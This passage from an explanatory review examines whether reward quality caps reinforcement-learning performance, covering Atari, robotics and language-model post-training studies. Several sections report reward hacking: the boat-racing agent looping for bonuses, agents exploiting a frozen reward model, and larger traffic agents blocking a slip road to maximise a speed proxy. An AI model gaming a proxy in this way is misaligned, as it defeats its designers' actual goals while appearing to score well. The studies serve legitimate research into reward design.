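| Seaquest, Q*bert | Eventually came close, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially, but never matched it |
| Enduro | Did better with human comparisons |

The agent seems to have learned more slowly in Seaquest and Q*bert, and to have hit a lower ceiling in Space Invaders and Breakout. In Breakout, it scored about 20, or 50 with enough comparisons, so better information about the reward did raise its performance. This is close to the experiment the definition calls for, though the runs were finite and each simulated condition had only three runs.

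Enduro is a driving game in which an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing one, which gave the agent useful feedback before it could score. The agent trained on their preferences beat one trained by a similar algorithm on the true score. But human judgement was not always better than the simulated judge. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human preferences failed to complete the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

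In one of their tests, only the timing of the comparisons changed. When all of them came from the beginning of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. The early clips showed poor play, so the learned reward was unreliable for the better play that came later. A fixed learned reward can therefore become less accurate as the policy improves.

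Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined preferences with demonstrations recorded from human play. They trained agents on nine games for 50 million steps, with up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from preferences alone. In Hero, more comparisons did not help unless the agent also had demonstrations. All three games are hard to explore, and an agent that never reaches the interesting parts of a game produces no clips of them for anyone to judge. In these games, more information about the reward made no difference until demonstrations improved exploration.

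Ibarz and colleagues then stopped updating a finished reward model and trained a new agent from scratch on its output. In some games, the model's predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. The model had seemed adequate while it was still being updated, because new comparisons from people could correct its mistakes as the agent found them.

### Random errors and hand-built rewards

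Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, studied errors that the agent cannot exploit. They replaced rewards with wrong values at random, using fixed error rates, and then corrected for the errors on average. For a reward of 0 or 1, the correction amounts to

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

where J is Youden's J. With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, an observed 1 becomes 1.14 and an observed 0 becomes −0.29. The corrected reward then averages exactly 1 when the true reward is 1, and exactly 0 when it is 0. On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, by more than 80% at error rates of both 10% and 30%.

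Only the reward changed in this comparison, but the gain is not clear evidence of a higher ceiling. The correction is a positive rescaling, which normally leaves the best policy unchanged. Learning may have been faster or more stable at the new scale. In a game of variable length, subtracting the false-positive rate could also remove an incentive to survive longer. A score after a fixed amount of training cannot distinguish between these explanations.

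Learning can be much slower when the reward is exact but infrequent, as it was for one of OpenAI's Dota 2 agents. Matches are long, and OpenAI's agents normally earned extra rewards for things like kills and gold. *OpenAI Five*, a 2018 post, describes a one-against-one agent rewarded only for winning or losing. The agent learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway through training, but it still reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, the level of a semi-professional. OpenAI's best agent with the extra rewards reached 90. The runs were not matched, so the 20-point gap does not show that rewarding only the result lowers the ceiling. Someone who stopped the run during the stall might also have mistaken it for the ceiling. OpenAI kept the extra rewards for the full five-against-five system, which it described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

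Extra rewards can also replace the intended task. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an OpenAI boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon collecting such rewards instead of finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players on average while crashing into other boats and catching fire. People can finish the course, so the task itself was not the limit. But OpenAI did not report training the same algorithm on race position, which would have shown how well it could race. The example therefore shows that the reward favoured the wrong policy, but not how much it reduced true performance.

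### More capable agents, lower true scores

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They kept each reward fixed and made the agents more or less capable by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the accuracy of its observations.

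More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway where other cars were trying to join from a slip road. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to help the traffic merge, while larger ones learned to block the slip road, which kept the motorway moving quickly but left the cars behind the blockage standing still. The true reward dropped sharply once networks passed a certain size.

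This fits Gupta and Joshi's point that a policy may be too weak to exploit a flaw. A bad proxy can therefore look harmless when tested with a small model.

In both the traffic and Oware results, true performance rises and then falls as network size increases. In the traffic task, though, the larger networks earned more of the reward they were trained on, so they had become better at the wrong objective. The larger Oware networks were trained on the right objective, winning, and won less often. A better reward is therefore the obvious remedy only for the traffic agents.

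## What have robots shown about ceilings set by the reward?

Unlike a game, loading a dishwasher has no built-in score, so a robot's designer has to infer from cameras and other sensors whether the robot succeeded. Engineers may write a formula over measurements such as distance and speed, ask people to label or compare attempts, or train a vision model to judge videos of them. Each of these methods can misjudge an attempt. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

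Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, because a simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so it can score each attempt accurately. Real robots also have limits that no reward can remove, such as the power of their motors.

### What should a racing drone optimise?

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as possible. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, investigated why reinforcement learning beats optimal control at this task. Optimal control is the traditional engineering approach, in which a computer uses a mathematical model of the drone to calculate the best commands. Minimising lap time directly is too slow to do in flight, so both approaches optimise a substitute. Song and colleagues compared three:

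- *Trajectory tracking* computes the fastest trajectory in advance and penalises the drone for not being where the plan puts it at each moment.
- *Contouring control* rewards progress along a planned path and penalises distance from it, but sets no timetable.
- *Gate progress* has no planned path and rewards the drone for getting closer to the centre of the next gate.

They used optimal control for the two objectives with a plan, and reinforcement learning for gate progress. The gate-progress reward at step k is

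r(k) = ‖g_k − p_{k−1}‖ − ‖g_k − p_k‖ − 0.01 ‖ω_k‖

where g is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its rate of rotation. A collision costs 10 and finishing the race earns 10. The first two terms have the form of the potential-based bonus that Ng and colleagues described, but without its discount factor. Between two gates they add up to the distance gained, however long the drone takes. Flying faster pays only because the algorithm discounts later rewards, so gate progress is also a proxy for lap time.

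The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights. The simple simulator uses the same basic physics as the optimal-control calculations and the policy's training. The realistic one models the aerodynamics in more detail.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning on gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
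| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

These tests changed the objective and the method together, so Song and colleagues separated them in simulation. When they trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the trajectory-tracking objective, it followed the planned trajectory less closely than optimal control did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. Both methods flew the course in 4.9 seconds in the simple simulator and did badly in the realistic one.

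They then ran an experiment very close to the one that defines a reward-limited ceiling. They used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm to train one policy on trajectory tracking and another on gate progress. Both policies flew well in the simple simulator. In the realistic simulator, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate and kept its lap times low.

How well the tracking objective works depends on how accurately the drone is modelled. If the drone behaves exactly as predicted, it should follow the fastest trajectory, and tracking did produce the shortest lap times in the simple simulator. But once the drone falls behind, the objective still penalises it for missing a schedule it can no longer meet.

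Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning wins because it optimises a better objective. The evidence is strong for trajectory tracking in simulation, but they did not test the objective separately from the method on the real drone. They also did not train a policy on the contouring objective, and there is some reason to think such a policy would have done well. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a study of automated driving, describes an agent that achieved superhuman lap times in the racing simulator Gran Turismo. The agent was rewarded for progress along the centre of the track and penalised for hitting walls. *Race to Recovery* treats this reward as the contouring objective, optimised directly instead of through a planner. The planned path may therefore have limited optimal control less than the way optimal control used that path.

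When Song and colleagues built a more powerful drone, hardware became a more likely limit than the reward. Their policy completed all 15 test laps, reached 108 km/h and came close to a theoretical best lap time calculated from an approximate model. It used full throttle at high speed, and an old battery made its laps slower in one trial. A better reward could have added little. The policy also beat three champion human pilots, though it had near-perfect position data from motion capture and reacted with less delay than they did.

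### Rewards written by a language model

Eureka, a system built by Ma and colleagues, applies the kind of reward search that Singh and Sorg ran on small agents to much more complicated robots. It gives the language model GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short task description, and GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as code. Eureka trains a policy on each and evaluates the policies with the task's own score. It then gives GPT-4 the best reward, with a summary of how each part of it changed during training, and asks for 16 more. With five rounds and five restarts, it tries 400 candidate rewards per task. This is practical only because a simulator running on graphics processors can speed up training up to a thousandfold.

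Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of simulated robot. Twenty of the tasks used a pair of robotic hands, for example to pass an object from one to the other. They compared Eureka's rewards with expert rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They tested every final reward with the same learning algorithm, PPO, using the same settings and five training runs. Those settings favoured the expert rewards, because engineers had tuned them to work with those rewards.

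Eureka's rewards matched or beat the expert ones on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), including 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. The abstract says they outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of tasks, but that count includes ties. The average improvement was 52% on a normalised scale. The robot, simulator and algorithm stayed the same, so the expert rewards must have been limiting at least some of the policies.

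It is less clear that they lowered the ceiling. Training had a fixed length, so a better reward may only have made learning faster. Each run's result was also the best of ten checkpoints, which would hide any decline late in training. Eureka also chose its rewards using the same score that Ma and colleagues used for the final comparison, and nobody knows how many versions the experts tried.

Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert ones. A few correlated negatively and still produced much better policies. When Ma and colleagues started the search from an expert reward, the result beat both that reward and Eureka's usual one on every task they tried. They suggest people are good at choosing which quantities matter but worse at combining them into a reward.

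One Eureka experiment shows a failure of exploration. A policy trained from scratch on a Eureka reward to spin a pen continuously in a five-fingered hand never completed a single cycle. A second policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained on the spinning task with the same reward, and it learned to spin the pen many times in a row. The reward was therefore good enough, but the policy trained from scratch could not find the behaviour that earned it.

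The simulator's score can also be a flawed measure of what people want. Ma and colleagues used a person's written comments to revise the reward for a running humanoid. They then showed 20 other people videos of an agent trained on the revised reward and one trained on Eureka's original reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained on the revised reward, which ran somewhat slower but had a safer and steadier gait.

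### Teachers who give wrong answers

Another option is to learn the reward from comparisons between clips, as Christiano and colleagues did in Atari games. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, studied how mistakes in these comparisons affect simulated robots. Their tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button with a robot arm and sweeping an object into a hole. A program played the teacher. In its perfect form it always preferred the clip with more true reward, and each other version had one fault:

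- reversing 10% of its answers at random
- choosing with some randomness, so that it made more mistakes on close comparisons
- paying more attention to the end of each clip
- skipping a pair if neither clip showed anything useful
- calling two clips equal if their rewards were close

Lee, Smith and colleagues trained policies until their performance levelled off, then compared their true performance with that of policies trained directly on the true reward. Policies trained by the two teachers that gave wrong answers often did poorly. Teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties did little harm, and on the four-legged robot they worked better than a teacher that always answered perfectly.

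Independent errors at a rate of 10% should not lower the ceiling if the number of comparisons is unlimited. For example, if the teacher judges the same pair three times, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But these experiments used a fixed number of comparisons, ranging from 500 for some walking tasks to 20,000 for some arm tasks. After the last comparison, any errors in the learned reward remain, and the policy can level off below what it could otherwise reach. More comparisons should then raise the plateau, even if the teacher's error rate stays the same.

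This remedy can fail if the mistakes follow a pattern. People are more likely to choose wrongly when two clips look alike, or when they overlook a small detail that matters. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated several such patterns at overall error rates of 10% to 40%. In one, the teacher answers correctly unless the learned reward scores the two clips similarly, in which case it always answers wrongly. Repeating such a question straight away would produce the same wrong answer.

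Li and colleagues tested RIME, a method that tries to detect and discard wrong comparisons. *RIME* (2024) simulates mistakes with a teacher that reverses every answer with the same fixed probability. Li and colleagues found that RIME's performance dropped significantly under some of the patterned errors, and that methods with no filter did better than RIME in most settings. One likely reason is that consistent errors resemble real preferences, so a filter designed for scattered errors treats them as correct.

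Patterned errors can, however, do less harm than random ones. On the two-legged robot, RIME performed better with errors linked to the force in the joints than with random errors at the same rate. A teacher's error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how much the robot's performance will drop.

### Rewards from a picture and a sentence

Vision-language models, which relate images to text, can provide a reward without anyone comparing clips. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used a family of such models called CLIP. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a sentence into another. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher when they point in closer directions. If the sentence is "a humanoid robot kneeling", an image of a kneeling robot should score higher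 than one of a standing robot.

Researchers trained a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses. One of them watched the attempts and counted each as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. It succeeded in every attempt at five poses, including kneeling and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, but in none at standing on one leg or crossing its arms.

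For kneeling, Rocamonde and colleagues also varied the size of the CLIP model that supplied the reward. The success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. The reward's accuracy, measured against human labels, improved smoothly with model size, so a moderate gain in accuracy accompanied the whole jump in success. The pass mark may exaggerate that jump, since a robot that knelt for 45% of the time would count as a failure, and each model had only two training runs. Even so, a difference this large is good evidence that the smaller models' rewards were the limit. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) found the same trend in two other visual settings, where larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents.

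The reward also depended on how realistic the simulation looked and where the camera was placed. With the simulator's original graphics and the largest CLIP model, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours and backgrounds raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. The robot's body and the task were the same throughout, but the images CLIP scored were clearer.

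A similar problem arose in MountainCar, a task in which a car must reach the top of a hill. With plain graphics, CLIP's reward was highest in roughly the right place, but its values elsewhere guided the agent poorly, and it failed to learn. After Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures, the agent succeeded every time with most of the settings they tried. A reward can therefore favour roughly the right outcome and still leave the agent unable to learn to reach it.

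The failed poses are harder to diagnose. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this robot, because the simulator gives it round feet. Nobody trained the robot on an accurate reward for either pose, so we can't tell whether the reward was bad or the task was impossible.

### Rewarding the wrong behaviour or missing the right one

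Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, examined what kinds of mistakes these models make, using games instead of robots. The games were Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, where an agent carries out a series of instructions in a grid of rooms. The agents earned the game's own reward plus a bonus when a vision-language model judged that they had followed an instruction. The table compares their scores with those of agents that instead received a bonus for seeing new things.

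| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With bonus based on the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With bonus based on recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| With bonus for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Agents did worse with the instruction bonuses than with no bonus, especially in Minigrid and Crafter. False positives were common. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. The models also gave high scores to clips played backwards, and to clips paired with an instruction not to do what the clip showed.

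Huang and colleagues compared the effects of false negatives and false positives, starting with an accurate bonus for reaching each subgoal. They created false negatives by removing the bonus from a percentage of the places that earned it. For false positives, they kept every correct bonus and added a small one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering the same percentage of the map. The false positives reduced the final score more.

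Equal false-positive and false-negative rates reduce Youden's J by the same amount, so J alone would not predict this result. A map has far more wrong places than subgoals, so equal rates produce many more false positives than false negatives. The false rewards also stay in fixed places, so an agent can learn to exploit them. Huang and colleagues add that their tasks, where correct rewards are very rare, may overstate the harm from false positives.

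They then designed a stricter bonus. The agent receives it only once, when the model's score passes a high threshold, and it is smaller for instructions that the model seems to detect too often. This reduces false positives but may miss some correct behaviour. For the agent whose bonus was based on the current frame, the score rose from 12.4 to 37.5 in Minigrid and rose slightly to 0.162 in Montezuma's Revenge, but fell from 9.4 to 7.95 in Crafter. False positives therefore seem to do more damage than missed correct behaviour in some tasks and less in others.

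### Does a more accurate reward help a real robot?

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better performance on a real robot arm. Its reward models score a video of an attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the researchers created some from videos of successes. They paired a video with an instruction that the robot had not carried out, or cut the video off before the robot had finished.

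They trained two models in this way, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with 20 others on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked. The 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.665 points, compared with 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. Accuracy varied greatly between robots and settings. GPT-5's average error was 0.283 on one set of videos and 1.366 on another, so a model's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it judges a particular task.

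In simulation, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained policies on three manipulation tasks, using reward models of varying accuracy, until performance levelled off. They found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of the reward and the performance of the policy. Training until performance levelled off makes this better evidence about ceilings than a comparison after brief training.

They also tested a learned success detector, which gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Policies trained on it did significantly worse than those trained on a learned progress score, which worked almost as well as the simulator's own record of successes. A success detector gives no credit to an attempt that nearly works, and a single misjudgement flips the reward between 0 and 1. Either could explain the difference. The main benefit of progress scores was faster learning, so the result does not show that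 a success detector lowers the ceiling.

For the real robot, they started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks. The reward came from a person, from their 8-billion model or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They then measured success over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
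| Before further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

More accurate rewards led to higher success on both tasks. The arm and the starting policy cannot explain the poor results with Gemini's rewards, because both were the same when a person provided the reward. The two models also used the same scale from 1 to 5, so the difference in success with their rewards is fairly convincing evidence that accuracy mattered.

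The remaining gap between the 8-billion model and the person is less certain. On the monkey task it was 10 successes against 15, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much roughly 15% of the time. The person also gave only rewards of 0 or 1, so the type of reward changed along with its accuracy. Finally, 20 trials of a trained policy show little about how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

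Exploration may also have mattered. An attempt could last up to 70 steps, so 6,000 steps allowed about 86 full-length attempts. At the starting success rate of 5%, only about four of these would have moved the monkey correctly. A reward model that failed to reward two of them would have removed half of the policy's early examples of success. With more training, the policy might have produced enough successes to make up for such mistakes, in which case the less accurate rewards only slowed its learning. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues stopped every real-robot run after the same number of steps, so their results show that better rewards helped within that limit, but not where each policy would have levelled off.

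## Does language-model post-training level off as compute grows?

Language-model post-training leveled off in at least one very long run with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Most runs stop earlier, often while the score is still rising, so researchers fit a curve to the scores they have and extend it. Whether they predict a ceiling depends largely on the shape of the curve they choose.

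### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, holding out 1,000 of them for testing. The reward was +1 if an automatic checker accepted the final answer and −1 if it did not. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the average share of correct attempts, called the pass rate. They fitted this curve to the results:

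R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R(C) is the pass rate, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that point. B and C_mid therefore describe how quickly the pass rate approaches A.

The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute divides the remaining gap to A by about 2^B. B was 1.92 for the team's standard recipe, so each doubling in that range left about a quarter of the remaining gap.

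Khatri and colleagues' longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 0.645. The later scores followed the curve closely and levelled off near 0.65. They also fitted a power law with a ceiling, A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, to the same scores. This gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the scores before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's ceiling stayed at 0.645.

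This is good evidence that the run levelled off, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict a ceiling early. The fitted values imply that the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and 98% by the end of the run, so the S-shaped curve correctly predicted only the last few per cent of the gain.

### Ceilings that moved under the same reward

Several changes to the training method raised the fitted ceiling even though the grader stayed the same. The clearest example involves rounding errors. One program generates the responses and another updates the model. For each token, the algorithm weights the update by the ratio of the token's probability under the model being updated to its probability when the response was generated. The two programs round numbers slightly differently, which distorts this ratio. Khatri and colleagues reduced the distortion by calculating the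 model's final layer in 32-bit precision, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

The grader did not cause the nine-point shortfall in the original run, which was projected to level off at 0.52. That estimate is fairly rough because the original method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours and the fits ignored the first 1,500. This left about 13 measurements for estimating A, B and C_mid.

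The rule for using the probability ratio also affected the fitted ceiling. DAPO, a popular rule, limits how far the ratio can push an update. Raising its upper limit raised the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. Two other rules, CISPO and GSPO, reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. Smaller improvements came from leaving out groups of responses that were all correct or all wrong, and from dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time.

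The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the fitted ceilings were all within 0.02 of each other, which the team treats as the margin of error because its three repeat runs differed by a similar amount. Even removing the precision fix made little difference. The fix seems to have helped the original method mainly because that method was sensitive to numerical errors. It helped again when the team trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout. How much a single change raises the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

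Other changes did raise the ceiling of the full recipe:

| Version of ScaleRL | Fitted ceiling (A) | Midpoint (C_mid), GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer responses allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer responses and larger batches slowed learning but raised the level that performance approached. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the standard version had made about 70% of its eventual gain, while the version with longer responses had made only about 12%.

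Whether a run has levelled off can also depend on the test. In runs with small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

Khatri and colleagues did not test a more accurate grader, so their results don't show whether one would have raised the ceiling further. They changed the reward once, by penalising long responses instead of cutting them off, and the fitted ceiling stayed within the margin of error. The ceilings also apply to measured performance, which can differ from true performance if the grader makes mistakes.

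### Estimating a ceiling from early scores

A hypothetical run shows why it is hard to infer a ceiling while the pass rate is still rising. Suppose the true curve has R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours. A researcher measures pass rates of 0.45 at 4,000 GPU-hours and 0.54 at 16,000, then draws a straight line through the two points with compute on a logarithmic scale. The line rises by 0.09 each time compute quadruples.

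| GPU-hours | True curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 4,000 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 16,000 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 32,000 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| 64,000 | 0.582 | 0.630 |
| 256,000 | 0.595 | 0.720 |

An earlier measurement at 1,000 GPU-hours would also have fallen exactly on the line. The researcher would then have three points on a straight line, covering a sixteenfold increase in compute, even though the run can never pass 0.60.

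The reason is that an S-curve is nearly straight in the middle. If q is the share of the total gain made so far, the slope of the curve against the natural logarithm of compute is

(A − R₀) × B × q(1 − q)

The last factor peaks at 0.25 when q = 0.5 and falls only to 0.21 at q = 0.3 or 0.7. The slope therefore changes by less than a fifth over the middle 40% of the run's gain, which spans more than a fivefold increase in compute when B = 1.

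Even a researcher who assumes that the curve has a ceiling might not be able to tell from the early scores whether it is 0.60 or 0.80. An S-curve with a ceiling of 0.80, a midpoint of about 18,500 GPU-hours and B of 0.55 passes through the same points at 4,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours. At 1,000 it gives 0.38 instead of 0.36, but noise could hide that difference, and discarding the earliest scores would remove it. At 64,000 the curve reaches 0.63, the same as the straight line, which has no ceiling.

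Doubling the run to 32,000 GPU-hours would not help much either, because the true curve and the straight line are less than 0.02 apart at that point. The researcher would have to train for about four times as long to see a clear difference, or find some other reason to prefer one shape.

### Runs without a visible ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a good fit without any ceiling below a perfect score. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 maths problems. They tested them on 500 held-out problems and measured the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate. For each model,

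log L = −k log C + E

where k and E depend on the model's size. This is a power law. If k were 0.1, for example, ten times as much compute would reduce the failure rate by about a fifth, from 50% to 40%, and another tenfold increase would reduce it to 32%.

When fitted to models with up to 32 billion parameters, the law also predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. It could predict the later steps of a run from the early ones. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, although they scored lower than Qwen models of similar size.

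Tan and colleagues do report "saturation", but they mean that larger models stop learning faster, not that scores stop rising. They describe the learning rate of a model with N parameters as

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where K_max is the limit that k approaches for very large models, and N₀ is the size at which k reaches half of it. Larger models learned faster, but the advantage shrank above 32 billion parameters. For a given amount of compute, the 32-billion model at first did better than the 72-billion one, because it could take more training steps.

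These results are compatible with the plateau that Khatri and colleagues observed. A power law in the failure rate is the same as their alternative formula, A − D/C^B, with A set to 1. They got this shape when they fitted the formula to the first half of a run that later levelled off near 0.65. Tan and colleagues describe the steady trend as holding during "the rapid performance ascent". Their best Qwen model reached about 59% on the held-out problems, so their runs may have ended before the curve began to level off.

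The plateau could also come from repeating the same problems, since Khatri and colleagues spent extra compute on further passes through their training set. Tan and colleagues tested repetition by training on smaller sets while keeping the total number of problem uses the same. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. Moderate repetition is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

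Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps and then continued each run to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

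Both the straight line and the S-curve fitted the first 200 steps well, each accounting for between about 85% and 99% of the variation in scores on individual benchmarks. After step 200, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on maths and code began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better, even though this model had been improving faster. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, its fitted line rose by about 6.6 percentage points per doubling of compute, compared with 3.9 for the model trained only on maths.

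In maths, predictions from both shapes stayed accurate until the runs ended at about twice the compute. Cheng and colleagues didn't test them beyond that point, so they might have remained accurate for longer. The predictions were less reliable in coding and planning.

The fitted ceilings were much less trustworthy than the predictions. On MATH500, a standard maths benchmark, the maths-only model's best-fitting curve had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. The other model's fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. Both fits used the same scores, so the ten-point difference came only from the choice of horizontal axis. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values do not establish a model's long-run limit.

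They also offer a theoretical reason why the two fits are similar. In their simplified model, a policy chooses a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer, and training makes valid strategies more likely. Over a narrow enough range of training, both shapes closely approximate the resulting scores, and the maximum error shrinks roughly with the square of the range's width. We should therefore expect both to fit a short stretch of training closely, whether or not scores eventually level off.

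### What laboratories have reported

Companies have rapidly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, only 3.75% of the compute it had used for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

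Companies have published much less about what they gained from each increase. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a post announcing a new model, is one of the more detailed public statements. It reports that the model's pass rate on its training problems and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps. Accuracy also grew on problems outside the training data. Meta describes the gains as smooth and predictable.

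This is useful evidence that reinforcement learning kept improving a commercial model throughout the period shown. But a straight line over a limited range does not rule out a ceiling, as the invented run shows, and the post is also a product announcement. Meta's reward also penalized long thinking, which makes the curve harder to interpret. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its responses again to score higher. An accuracy curve alone does not show these changes.

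### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

When performance rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. In October 2025, Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* argued that this factor is so large that further increases in compute will soon become unaffordable. That argument would hold even if performance had no ceiling.

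Ord compares two ways to use compute on a reasoning model. A company can train the model with more reinforcement learning, or let the finished model think longer on each problem, which is called inference scaling. OpenAI's o1 announcement charted AIME scores against each use of compute. According to Ord, both charts cover about a hundredfold increase in compute. Longer thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more training raised it from about 33% to 66%.

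The training line is therefore about half as steep. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute, compared with 100 times for longer thinking. A later OpenAI chart covering the training of both o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000 times.

The same rule implies that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as tripling the amount of thinking. Ord checked this against charts of performance by number of tokens used. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. On two other benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which would fit if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in training. But Ord infers that increase from the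 pattern, so this comparison is not an independent test.

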